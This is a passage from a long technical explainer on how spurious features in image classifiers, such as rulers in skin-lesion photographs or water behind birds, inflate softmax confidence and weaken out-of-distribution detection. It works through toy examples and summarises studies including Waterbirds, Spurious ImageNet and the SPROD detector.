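An AUROC of 50% is compatible with any effect of the ruler on a single image. Suppose three clean photographs have confidences of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and three photographs with rulers have the same values. The AUROC is 50%, with ties counted as half. If the confidences for the ruler photographs become 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 when the rulers are edited out, each ruler had raised the confidence by 0.10, and the lesions were harder to classify than those in the clean photographs. If they become 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 instead, each ruler had lowered the confidence by 0.05, and the lesions were easier.

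Only comparing each image with a copy that lacks the artefact can separate these possibilities. Anthony and Kamnitsas's evidence for a rise consists of individual pairs in which the network is more confident about the original image than about the copy. They do not report the average change over the 478 pairs. Their examples are enough to refute the idea that an unfamiliar object always lowers confidence, but they don't show how often confidence rises or by how much.

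If rulers had no consistent effect and each edit moved confidence up or down at random, the classifier would still be more confident about roughly half of the 250 ruler photographs than about their copies. The number would usually fall between about 110 and 140. A count well above 140 would suggest that rulers tend to raise confidence, and the average change would show whether the effect was large enough to matter. Both are easy to compute from the existing pairs.

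The examples come with saliency maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Besides the general limits of saliency maps, a map can highlight an object because of how the method works. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that another method, GradCAM++, consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of skin photographs, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. That criticism may not apply to layer-wise relevance propagation. The change in confidence within a pair is stronger evidence than the maps because it doesn't depend on them.

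The pairs have a weakness too, because an edited copy is only an approximation of the photograph that the doctor would have taken without the ruler. Whoever paints out a ruler has to invent the skin underneath. The invented patch may be too smooth, or it may have a visible border, and where the ruler covered part of the lesion the edit has to invent some of the lesion as well. Let c be the confidence for the original photograph, c′ the confidence for the edited copy, and c* the confidence for the photograph that nobody took. The measured difference is then

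c − c′ = (c − c*) + (c* − c′)

The first term is the true effect of the ruler, and the second is the error from editing. If the edit lowers the confidence from 0.85 to 0.80, a ruler with no effect will appear to raise it by 0.05. Researchers can estimate this error by painting over a similar strip of skin in photographs that never had a ruler, where good editing should change the confidence very little. Large rises, or rises that remain after different people have made the edits, are hard to explain as editing error.

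The result also may not extend to every unfamiliar artefact. When Anthony, Liang and colleagues used softmax confidence to detect ink marks on pills and metal nuts, the AUROC ranged from 45% to 78%, so confidence fell noticeably for some of the marks.

### What "never in training" leaves open

Anthony and Kamnitsas name correlations in the training data as one of the causes of the higher confidence. These correlations can matter even when the artefact was never in the training data, because they can involve something that looks similar. A network trained without rulers may still have learned that thin dark lines go with one diagnosis, perhaps from hairs or from the edges of a certain kind of lesion. The markings on a ruler could then activate the same features. The researchers sorted the skin photographs by whether they contained a ruler, so photographs without one could still contain other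 objects with straight edges or strong contrasts.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A direct test would be to train one group of networks on data in which thin lines are correlated with a diagnosis and another on data in which they are equally common in every class, then run both groups on the same photographs with rulers. If confidence rose only in the first group, the correlation would be responsible. If it rose in both, the cause would have to be something else, such as the way many networks extrapolate to unusually strong activations.

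Old and new artefacts are also harder to separate outside a controlled experiment. Developers often start from a network already trained on a huge general collection of pictures, which may well include rulers and handwriting. Anthony and colleagues excluded large pre-trained models from their 2026 study because the models had probably been trained on the test images or similar artefacts. A product built on such a model may have been trained on images of rulers even if its medical training set contained none.

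## How does a correlation in the training data become high confidence?

A classifier with two features is enough to show how an artefact can raise confidence, and when it lowers confidence instead. Suppose the classifier has to distinguish melanoma from nevus, which are equally common in its training data. Its core feature, c, measures how irregular the lesion's edge is. Its spurious feature, s, measures how much of the picture thin dark lines cover. The lines are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but they were more common in the training photographs of melanomas.

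### From two measurements to a probability

In this example, each feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the class, as Ming, Yin and Li assume in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Both features average 1 in melanomas and −1 in nevi. Within each class, they vary independently, with a variance of 1 for the core feature and 0.5 for the spurious feature.

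The probability of melanoma depends on how much more likely the measured values are in melanomas than in nevi. For a feature x with averages ±μ and variance σ², the logarithm of that ratio is

((x + μ)² − (x − μ)²) / 2σ² = (2μ/σ²) x

The best weight for a feature is therefore 2μ/σ², which is 2 for the core feature and 4 for the spurious one. Thin lines count for twice as much as the lesion's edge because they vary less within each class. Nothing in the formula stands for medical relevance. Together the two features give

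P(melanoma) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2c + 4s)))

The sum 2c + 4s is the melanoma logit minus the nevus logit, so this is just the softmax for two classes. An artefact that adds 1 to the spurious feature raises the sum by 4, whatever the lesion looks like:

| Lesion | Core feature | Without the artefact (s = 0) | With the artefact (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear, slightly more like a melanoma | 0.2 | melanoma, 0.60 | melanoma, 0.99 |
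| Unclear, slightly more like a nevus | −0.2 | nevus, 0.60 | melanoma, 0.97 |
| Fairly clear nevus | −1.5 | nevus, 0.95 | melanoma, 0.73 |
| Very clear nevus | −3 | nevus, 0.998 | nevus, 0.88 |

The artefact makes the classifier nearly certain about both unclear lesions and reverses its diagnosis of one. It also reverses the diagnosis of the fairly clear nevus, but the 3 points of opposing evidence leave a margin of only 1 point, so confidence falls. The classifier still diagnoses the very clear nevus correctly, but with less confidence.

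Confidence depends on how far the sum is from zero. Adding 4 increases that distance only if the sum started above −2, which for these lesions means a core feature above −1. This is true of 98% of melanomas and half of all nevi. Suppose someone adds the artefact to every lesion, each with s = 0 beforehand. The classifier then misdiagnoses half of the nevi with more confidence than before, and another 34% with less. It still diagnoses the remaining 16% correctly, but with less confidence.

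An artefact correlated with nevi subtracts from the sum instead, which mirrors the results in the table. An artefact can also change the core feature. If a ruler hides part of an irregular edge and lowers c by 1, the sum rises by only 2.

### Old artefacts and new lookalikes

An artefact can raise the spurious feature in two ways. It may have been correlated with a label in training, as rulers are where doctors mostly measure suspicious moles. Or it may be new to the network but activate a pattern that was correlated with a label for some other reason. For example, a ruler might activate a pattern of thin dark lines that came from hairs in the training photographs. Only the second way can apply to Anthony and Kamnitsas's experiment, because no training image contained a ruler.

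The output layer receives only the activations, so it treats these cases alike. But a new artefact can push a feature beyond its range in training. A ruler may have dozens of fine marks where a training photograph had three or four hairs. Suppose the ruler raises s to 3, a value that only about 2 in 1,000 training melanomas exceed. The sum for the unclear lesion with a core feature of 0.2 is then 12.4, and its confidence is 0.999996. Even the very clear nevus is classified as a melanoma, with a confidence of 0.998. The classifier had hardly any training examples in this range and extends the straight line it learned elsewhere.

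The two cases also need different checks. Counting the rulers in each diagnostic class of the training archive would reveal a correlation between rulers and melanoma. To detect the problem with a ruler that resembles hairs, someone would have to think of counting the hairs.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur give an example of a feature that goes beyond its training range. They added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 training image, whatever its label, so the line's presence could not help the network tell the classes apart. When they made the line brighter in the test images, as a camera fault might, the accuracy of a ResNet still fell by at least 27%.

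In another test by Nagarajan and colleagues, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one. The tint was unrelated to the animal, but accuracy fell by at least 20% when all the test pictures were greenish. The researchers traced the drop to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. Nobody would notice this correlation by looking at the pictures. Both experiments measured accuracy, so they show that such changes can alter the logits, but not that the changes raise confidence.

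### Calibrated until the correlation breaks

The two-feature classifier was trained correctly. On data like its training data, its output is the exact probability of melanoma, so no other rule based on c and s makes fewer errors. It is also calibrated, so 90% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.90 are right. Its accuracy and average confidence are both 96%, whereas the core feature alone would give an accuracy of 84%. A test on new patients from the same hospital would reveal no fault, and the classifier that uses the lines would score higher than one that uses only the core feature.

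Suppose a second hospital uses the classifier. It has the same mix of photographs with many lines and with few, but the lines are unrelated to the diagnosis. In half of the photographs the lines agree with the diagnosis by chance, and accuracy is still 96%. In the other half accuracy is 28%, but confidence still averages 87%. Overall, accuracy drops to 62%, while average confidence drops only to 92%. A classifier that used only the core feature would have kept its accuracy of 84%.

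The confidence of 0.99 for the unclear lesion with the artefact is therefore correct at the training hospital, where 99% of such lesions are melanomas, but too high at the second hospital, where only 60% are. Pasting a ruler into a picture also breaks the correlation, because the researcher's decision to paste it doesn't depend on the diagnosis. Adjusting the confidences on held-out pictures from the training hospital, for example by temperature scaling (dividing every logit by the same number), wouldn't help, because they are already correct there.

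Real networks may be poorly calibrated even on data like their training data. In the example, the two classes overlap, which limits how large the best weights are. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If some combination of features separates the training examples perfectly, this loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights have no such limit. Doubling both weights in the example raises the predicted probability for the unclear lesion from 0.60 to 0.69 without the artefact, and from 0.99 to 0.9998 with it.

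### Why training uses spurious features that it doesn't need

In the example, using the lines raises accuracy from 84% to 96%, so the network unsurprisingly learns to use them. Spurious features probably improve accuracy in much of medicine too, because a photograph often isn't enough to determine the diagnosis. But networks also rely on spurious features when the core features fully determine the label. An animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel, yet a network may rely on the grass or sand behind it.

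Nagarajan and colleagues studied this puzzle in linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs. In their simplest case, the core feature always equals the label, coded as 1 or −1, and the spurious feature usually does. They considered the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap on either side of the boundary. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting weights, approaches this classifier if it runs long enough on separable data. In the simplest case, the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, however strong the correlation, as long as the training data include some exceptions to it. Correlation alone therefore doesn't explain the behaviour, and Nagarajan and colleagues found two further properties of the data that lead classifiers to rely on the spurious feature.

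They call one of them geometric skew. With real images, a classifier needs larger weights to separate many examples than to separate a few, perhaps because a larger set contains more hard cases. Let A be the size of the weights needed to separate all the images by core features alone, and B the size needed for only the exceptions, such as cows on sand. The max-margin classifier is the one that reaches a given margin with the smallest weights. If exceptions are rare, B is much smaller than A, and it is cheaper to classify most images by the background and use core features for the exceptions. For a spurious feature of ±1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight w satisfies

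1 − 2√(B/A) ≤ w ≤ A/B − 1

If B/A is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Changing the background then reduces a margin of 1 by at least 1.2, which puts the example on the wrong side of the boundary. If B/A is 0.8, w is at most 0.25, and the same change leaves a margin of at least 0.5.

Statistical skew arises because training is slow to remove the weight it gives a spurious feature early on. At first every example has a similar loss, so the first steps follow each feature's average agreement with the label. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of the examples and disagrees in 10%, the first step moves its weight 0.8 times as far as the weight of the core feature. Later steps could remove the spurious weight, but by then most predictions are right and the steps are tiny. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the spurious feature's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(t)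 after t steps. At that rate, the share left after 1,000 steps would take until about step 1,000,000 to halve.

They tested this on neural networks by adding a spurious feature to images so that it matched the label in half of them. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which boundary has the widest margin, so any effect had to come from the change in proportions. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on digits and CIFAR-10. The paper also proves that linear models on tasks of this kind don't rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent.

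Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute shortcut learning to the preference for wide margins itself. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input values each. One value determined the label perfectly. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was on a scale ten times larger. The rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but fewer than 40% of test examples when the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had memorised the noise in the training examples that contradicted the shortcut. The model had fewer weights than examples, so its size can't explain the failure. Puli and colleagues argue that training should aim for equal margins on all examples, and they prove that in this setting such a classifier uses only the reliable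 value.

### Simple features first

Another reason neural networks adopt artefacts is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn a simple feature in preference to a complex one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. To test the bias, they built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the image.

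All four network designs that Shah and colleagues tested on these images used only the digit. Randomly shuffling the photographs left the logits essentially unchanged. One of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use, so they weren't too hard to classify. The bias toward simple features also reduced accuracy on artificial data, where small networks relied on a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and ignored complex features that allowed 100%.

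A network that relies only on the digit is as confident about a zero with a truck as about a zero with a car, although the two halves of the image now indicate different classes. Shah and colleagues warned that detectors based on softmax probabilities or logits may fail for this reason. The equivalent in the two-feature example is a core weight of zero. The artefact then makes the classifier 98% confident, rather than 73%, that the fairly clear nevus is a melanoma, because the lesion's edge no longer counts against that diagnosis.

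High confidence can also keep a network from learning the core features. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that once a classifier uses a shortcut to fit most examples confidently, the loss on those examples flattens and provides little further signal. With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit is one minus that class's probability. For an unclear melanoma whose correct class has a probability of 0.60, the gradient is 0.40, but it falls to 0.01 once an artefact has raised the probability to 0.99.

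Several papers from 2026 mathematically analyse the order in which networks learn features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that logits due to spurious features settle much faster than those due to core features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a network with one hidden layer. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is useful alone, while a third input agrees with the label in most examples. They prove that the network learns the third input first and that this suppresses learning of the true rule. The network's accuracy tends to 0% on examples where the third input misleads, even when there is enough data to learn the rule without that input present.

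The proof requires the misleading examples to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of these examples is fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule but continues to respond to the spurious input. If larger networks do the same, one could classify skin lesions well and still respond to a ruler in the image.

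Researchers still disagree about how general the bias is. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues pointed out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because these made it easier to define a feature. They gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the images of digits and photographs. It treats the leading components in a spectral analysis as the most important features, and on that basis finds networks that do respond to the photograph.

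Training settings also affect how much a network relies on spurious features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates, meaning bigger steps in training, reduced this reliance across a wide range of datasets and network designs. One dataset was a ten-class version of the double images in which a tenth of the training examples broke the correlation. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. This seems to contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose network also learns from batches. But their proof requires very large batches, which leave little randomness in each step, so both results could be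 right.

The amount of data may also decide which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs some number of bits to describe, L, plus D extra bits for each of N images because its predictions are imperfect:

total cost = L + N × D

Suppose a rule based on a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.30, while a rule based on core features has L = 1,000 and D = 0.05. The shortcut rule needs fewer bits in total up to 3,600 images, and the core-feature rule needs fewer beyond that. But a third rule might also recognise which hospital a picture came from and adjust its prediction to match. If this rule has L = 10,000 and D = 0, it needs the fewest bits beyond 180,000 images. More data could therefore stop a network from relying on rulers and later lead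 it to recognise scanners. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits with small watermarks switched features in the order this theory predicts. Those images were partly artificial, so the dataset sizes at which a medical network would switch are unknown.

### Unknown objects with any level of confidence

In the examples so far, the image contains a lesion, and the artefact points to the same class as the lesion or to a different one. Ming and colleagues consider "spurious OOD inputs", which belong to no known class but contain a feature spuriously correlated with one. For a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds, a photo of a boat on water is such an input if the classifier has learned to associate water with waterbirds. In dermatology, it could be a picture of skin with a ruler but no lesion.

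An invariant classifier, one whose best weights are the same in every environment, such as every hospital that supplied training data, can still use spurious features. Suppose that rulers go with melanoma at one hospital, where ink is uninformative, and that ink goes with melanoma at another, where rulers are uninformative. The total amount of ruler and ink can then predict melanoma equally well at both hospitals, so a classifier can use the total and still be invariant. Ming and colleagues prove that such a combination always exists if there are no more environments than spurious features and the environments' average features are linearly independent.

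Let s now stand for such a combination and 2β for its weight, and let η be the share of class 1 in the training data. An unknown object provides no core evidence, which in the theorem means that its core part is perpendicular to the direction separating the classes and so adds nothing to the logit. The probability of class 1 is then

P(class 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2βs + log(η/(1 − η)))))

For any probability q between 0 and 1, one can solve this equation for s:

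s = (1/2β) log(q(1 − η) / (η(1 − q)))

An unknown object with that value of s gets probability q, however close q is to 1. With equal classes and a weight of 4, as in the two-feature example, a probability of 0.99 requires s = 1.15, an ordinary value for a training melanoma. A probability of 0.999999 requires s = 3.45, which is far outside the usual range, but a ruler could produce it by activating a feature learned from hairs.

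The theorem shows only that inputs with these feature values exist in the mathematical model, where features have no upper limit. Pixel values do have a limit, so a real photograph may not be able to produce the most extreme feature values. The theorem also doesn't establish how common such inputs are. The same formula with q = 0.5 proves that there are spurious OOD inputs for which the classifier gives both classes equal probability, and a confidence threshold would reject those.

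The weighted sum can also grow without limit along core features, as it can along any direction that has a weight. In the example, a picture with no lines and a core feature of 6.9 also gets a probability of 0.999999, and a torn leaf might have an outline that ragged. Ming and colleagues contrast their result with an ideal classifier that uses only core features and gives every unknown object a probability of 0.5. That probability follows from their assumption that unknown objects contain no core evidence, but real ones may contain some.

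The spurious feature gives a reason to expect the problem at ordinary values. Water, rulers and ink are common in pictures of things the classifier doesn't know, and in the example a typical amount of them (s = 1) already gives a confidence of 0.98. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with real images, and Ming and colleagues also ran some on birds, faces and coloured digits.

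## Does a stronger correlation make unfamiliar inputs look more familiar?

If spurious features make a classifier confident about unknown objects, a stronger correlation between those features and the class labels in the training data should make such objects harder to detect. Ming and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from one photograph and pasted onto the background of another. They trained a ResNet18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds on three versions of the data, in which the background matched the bird (water behind waterbirds, land behind landbirds) in 50%, 70% or 90% of the pictures. At 50%, the background gives no information about the class.

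### Empty scenery, coloured digits and bald men

The researchers then gave the networks pictures of water and land with no bird in them, which are spurious OOD inputs. They also used three collections of unrelated images, one of house numbers and two of other scenes. The detector was the energy score, and the table gives averages over four training runs:

| Background matches the bird | FPR95, empty water and land | FPR95, unrelated images | Accuracy on birds |
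|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% | 96.9% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% | 96.6% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% | 94.7% |

The share of empty scenes that passed as familiar rose by about 14 points from the first version to the last. Single runs had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so with four runs per version the rise has a standard error of about 9 points. The rise is therefore only suggestive, and the share did not change between the 70% and 90% versions. The unrelated images give clearer evidence, since FPR95 rose by 29 to 38 points, or 2.3 to 4 standard errors, in each of the three collections.

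Ming and colleagues got their cleanest result from coloured digits. They trained networks to tell zeros from ones, with zeros mostly on red or purple backgrounds and ones mostly on green or pink. The spurious OOD inputs were other digits on the same colours. FPR95 rose from 5.4% to 13.5% to 30.5% as the share of training images whose colour matched the digit rose from 50% to 70% to 90%. The first two figures varied by only about 2 points between runs, so the increase is well beyond chance. Accuracy on zeros and ones was at least 99.97% throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

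Correlation is only part of the reason empty scenes are hard to detect. Even when the background was useless as a clue, the detector accepted 60% of them, compared with 19% of the unrelated images. An empty lake looks like a training picture with the bird missing, however strong the correlation is.

It is less obvious why house numbers become harder to detect when birds and backgrounds are more strongly correlated, but the cause may be a change in the scores of the familiar images. FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 95% of these images, so it depends on the ones with the least familiar scores. If a network relies on the background, a waterbird in a forest will be among them, because the bird and the forest favour different classes. A stronger correlation could make such exceptions look even less familiar, so the threshold would have to be looser to still accept 95% of the familiar images.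 It would then accept more house numbers too, even if their own scores stayed the same.

The results between 50% and 70% fit this explanation. FPR95 roughly doubled for the unrelated images, but their AUROC, which compares them with all the familiar images, fell by less than a point. Between 70% and 90%, the AUROC fell by 2 to 9 points, so the problem was no longer limited to the exceptions. Average scores for each group would show how much of the change came from the familiar images and how much from the unrelated ones.

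The predicted classes show that the networks were using the background. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. If they had ignored the background, these two figures would add up to about 100%, even for a network that strongly preferred one class.

Ming and colleagues also tested a correlation that nobody had built into the images. In their training set from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 83% of the grey-haired people were men and 83% of the people without grey hair were women. They tested a network trained to recognise grey hair on pictures of bald men. The energy score accepted 71% of these, compared with 14% of unrelated images, and the network classified 86.5% of them as grey-haired. "Not grey" would have been the better answer, so the error follows the correlation with sex. But age could also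 contribute, since bald men are more likely than other men to have wrinkles or grey stubble. Weakening the correlation from about 80% to 70% hardly changed FPR95 (71.3% to 70.2%).

Changing the score helped much more with unrelated images than with spurious OOD inputs. On Waterbirds with 70% matching backgrounds, softmax confidence accepted 47.5% of the unrelated images, while the Mahalanobis score accepted only 0.8%. For empty scenes, they accepted 74.7% and 69.4%. Training methods that aim for an invariant classifier also made little difference on empty scenes. The best of the five lowered the energy score's FPR95 by 3.4 points, well within the variation between runs. This agrees with the theorem that an invariant classifier can still be confident about spurious OOD inputs.

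### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

The birds and digits had artificial backgrounds. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for the same problem in ordinary photographs, using ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough on its own to make a classifier predict a class when the image contains no object of that class.

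Their search breaks each class's logit into parts. They multiply every activation in the last hidden layer by its weight for the class, which gives that activation's contribution to the logit. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, then groups these contributions into patterns that differ between training images of the class. The logit of an image x becomes

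logit(x) = constant + Σₗ αₗ(x)

where αₗ is the contribution of pattern l. For each pattern, the researchers looked at the training images with the largest contributions. They also started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase the contribution. If this produced a bird feeder without a hummingbird, the feeder was probably a harmful spurious feature. In an ordinary network such altered images look like noise, so they used one trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input.

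One person examined all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes. They included graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and flags for flagpoles. A feature can be harmful even if most of the training images don't contain it. For example, a feeder was clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

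Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 real photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people had to agree that each photograph contained the spurious feature but not the object, and the researchers kept it only if at least two of four classifiers predicted the class. Spurious ImageNet therefore can't show how often a bird feeder fools a classifier, because it excludes photographs of feeders that fooled fewer than two of the four.

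A smaller test avoids this selection. The researchers collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, of canals and buildings, and of American flags, without using any classifier to choose them. Their network predicted hummingbird for 6 of the feeders, gondola for 8 of the canal and building scenes, and flagpole for 7 of the flags. The average probabilities of these classes were 57%, 61% and 70%, compared with 0.1% if the probability were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes. Thirty photographs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the effect doesn't depend on the selection.

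They also removed the spurious patterns from the calculation with a correction called SpuFix, which sets αₗ to zero whenever a pattern marked as spurious makes a positive contribution and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. On the same thirty photographs, the average probabilities dropped to 13%, 13% and 5%, while ImageNet accuracy dropped only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Removing a few terms of the sum eliminated most of the confidence without any change to the photographs, which is the most direct evidence that learned spurious patterns supply that confidence.

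The network in that test is much less accurate than recent ones. Neuhaus and colleagues compared classifiers by measuring how well the probability each assigns to a class separates real examples of that class from photographs with only the spurious feature. The average AUROC was 63% for their own network and 80% for the more accurate ConvNeXt-L. It rose to 91% when ConvNeXt-L was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Learning to label bird feeders separately should make a network less likely to treat them as evidence of hummingbirds.

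The AUROC was far below average for some classes. For their own network it was 33% for bookshops, 28% for flagpoles and 25% for Band Aids, so photographs without the object usually received a higher probability than photographs with it. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the same network helped to choose the images. A high AUROC can also be misleading. The pre-trained ConvNeXt-L classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills, yet its AUROC for quills was 93% because it gave even higher probabilities to photographs with a real quill.

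### Five benchmarks with the object missing

In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) compared their own detector, SPROD, with eleven others on five sets of spurious OOD inputs, including Spurious ImageNet. In their main test, all twelve detectors used features from the same trained ResNet50, whose weights they left unchanged.

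Their Waterbirds data had matching backgrounds in 90% of the pictures. Their CelebA task was to tell blond from non-blond hair, with most of the blond people women and most of the others men. In UrbanCars, each car has both a background and an object beside it, and both usually match the type of car. Animals MetaCoCo contains 26 kinds of animal in eight kinds of surroundings, such as grass, snow or water. The researchers held out two animals at a time as unknown and used the other 24 as the known classes. The last three columns give the AUROC:

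| Benchmark | Known classes | Spurious OOD inputs | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis score | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 types of bird | scenes without a bird | 62.3% | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| CelebA | blond, non-blond | bald men | 46.0% | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| UrbanCars | urban car, country car | background and object without a car | 38.5% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 24 animals | 2 other animals | 79.7% | 62.9% | 82.1% |
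| Spurious ImageNet | 100 ImageNet classes | spurious feature alone | 83.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |

On UrbanCars and CelebA, softmax confidence was higher on the unknown images more often than not, when it should have been lower. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.3 points for UrbanCars and 1.4 for CelebA, so variation between runs doesn't explain values this far below 50%. The choice of network matters more. The CelebA result stayed below 50% with ResNets of 18, 34 and 101 layers and with two vision transformers, a newer type of network. The UrbanCars result did too, except with one of the transformers, DINOv2, where it was 64.3%.

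Zohrabi and colleagues explain how such a reversal can happen. A classifier that relies on the surroundings is more confident about an unknown image of an empty scene with typical surroundings than about a real car in the wrong surroundings. Exceptions like this car could also have loosened the threshold in the bird experiment.

Shared surroundings explain only part of the failure on UrbanCars. Softmax confidence was nearly useless even on unrelated images without the shared spurious feature, such as house numbers, where its AUROC was only 52.6%. The shared feature lowered the AUROC by 14 points. On CelebA the drop was much larger, from 77.5% to 46.0%. The CelebA result needs a different caution, because a classifier that confidently labels a bald man "non-blond" has failed to detect that the hair is missing, but the label is arguably correct.

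Softmax confidence did much better on the two benchmarks with many classes. A likely reason is that grass or snow surrounds many animals, so it raises several logits at once and the softmax divides the probability among them. With only two classes, a spurious feature that counts against one counts for the other. But the comparison doesn't show that the number of classes is responsible, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Zohrabi and colleagues note that the correlations in Animals MetaCoCo may be weaker than those in the two-class sets. One could test the effect of the number of classes by training on two of the 24 animals and then on more, while keeping the strength of the correlation the same.

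### How SPROD refines the class averages

SPROD, like the Mahalanobis score, measures how far an image's features are from those of the known classes. It uses ordinary distance and allows a class to have several centres, which the paper calls prototypes.

SPROD first scales every training image's feature vector to length 1, then averages the vectors in each class to get one prototype per class. If most waterbirds are on water, their prototype lies close to the features of water, and a waterbird on land can be far from that prototype.

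In the second step, SPROD uses these prototypes to classify the training images. It then splits each class into the images it classified correctly and those it mistook for another class, with a separate group for each wrong answer, and gives each group its own prototype. The assumption is that a waterbird mistaken for a landbird probably shares a spurious feature with landbirds. This lets SPROD look for unusual combinations of bird and background without background labels.

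Some unusual images are classified correctly and so end up in the wrong group. In the third step, SPROD therefore reassigns each training image to the nearest prototype of its own class and recomputes the averages once. A new image's score is the negative of its distance to the nearest prototype of any class.

A simplified example, without the scaling to length 1, shows why this helps. Suppose the first feature is 1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and the second is 2 for a water background and −2 for a land background. If 90% of the backgrounds match the birds, the first prototypes are (1, 1.6) for waterbirds and (−1, −1.6) for landbirds. A waterbird on land is closer to the landbird prototype, so it gets its own prototype in the second step. An empty water scene has no bird shape, so its first feature is 0.

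| Image | Features | Distance to nearest prototype at first | Distance after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 2.04 | 0 |
| Empty water scene | (0, 2) | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Before refinement, the empty scene looks more familiar than a real waterbird on land. Refinement corrects this order by making the waterbird look more familiar, but it doesn't make the empty scene look any less familiar.

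The experiments support this account. On Waterbirds, the first step alone performed well when only 50% of the backgrounds matched. At 90% every version did worse, but the full method lost the least. SPROD's lead is also smaller where its assumption fits less well. Most features in Spurious ImageNet, such as the feeder, lead a classifier to assign one class to images that belong to none of the classes, and they needn't cause confusion between known classes in training. SPROD's AUROC there was 85.3%, against 85.2% for the best of the other methods, and three of the others had a lower FPR95. CelebA was difficult for every method. SPROD nearly failed on it, accepting 94% of the bald men at the FPR95 threshold, which isn't apparent from its average AUROC of 85% over the five benchmarks.

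### Softmax and distance on identical features

Softmax confidence usually comes from a separately trained output layer, so it differs from SPROD in more than the formula for the final score. Zohrabi and colleagues therefore also computed a softmax from SPROD's own distances, using the same images, features and refined prototypes, with the negative of each distance as a logit. This performed substantially worse than the distance itself, especially on the benchmarks with two classes. The gap was smaller on Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet.

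This is again because the softmax depends only on differences, here between distances. Suppose a familiar image is 0.3 from one prototype and 0.9 from the other, while an unfamiliar one is 0.8 and 1.4 away. Both differences are 0.6, so the softmax gives both images a confidence of 65%. The distance to the nearest prototype still distinguishes them, at 0.3 for the familiar image and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one.

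Softmax confidence therefore fails partly because of the score, not the features. In these cases the hidden layer still contained information that the image was unfamiliar, and the softmax discarded it. Correlations can still matter because they affect the features, which determine what information is available to the score. When Zohrabi and colleagues raised the share of matching backgrounds on Waterbirds from 50% to 90%, detection generally got worse, especially for confidence-based methods. Training the whole network on the bird pictures, instead of leaving its features unchanged, usually made detection worse too. This affected feature-based methods more, as expected if training adapts the features to the task and its shortcuts.

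### Unknown objects and known objects beside an artefact

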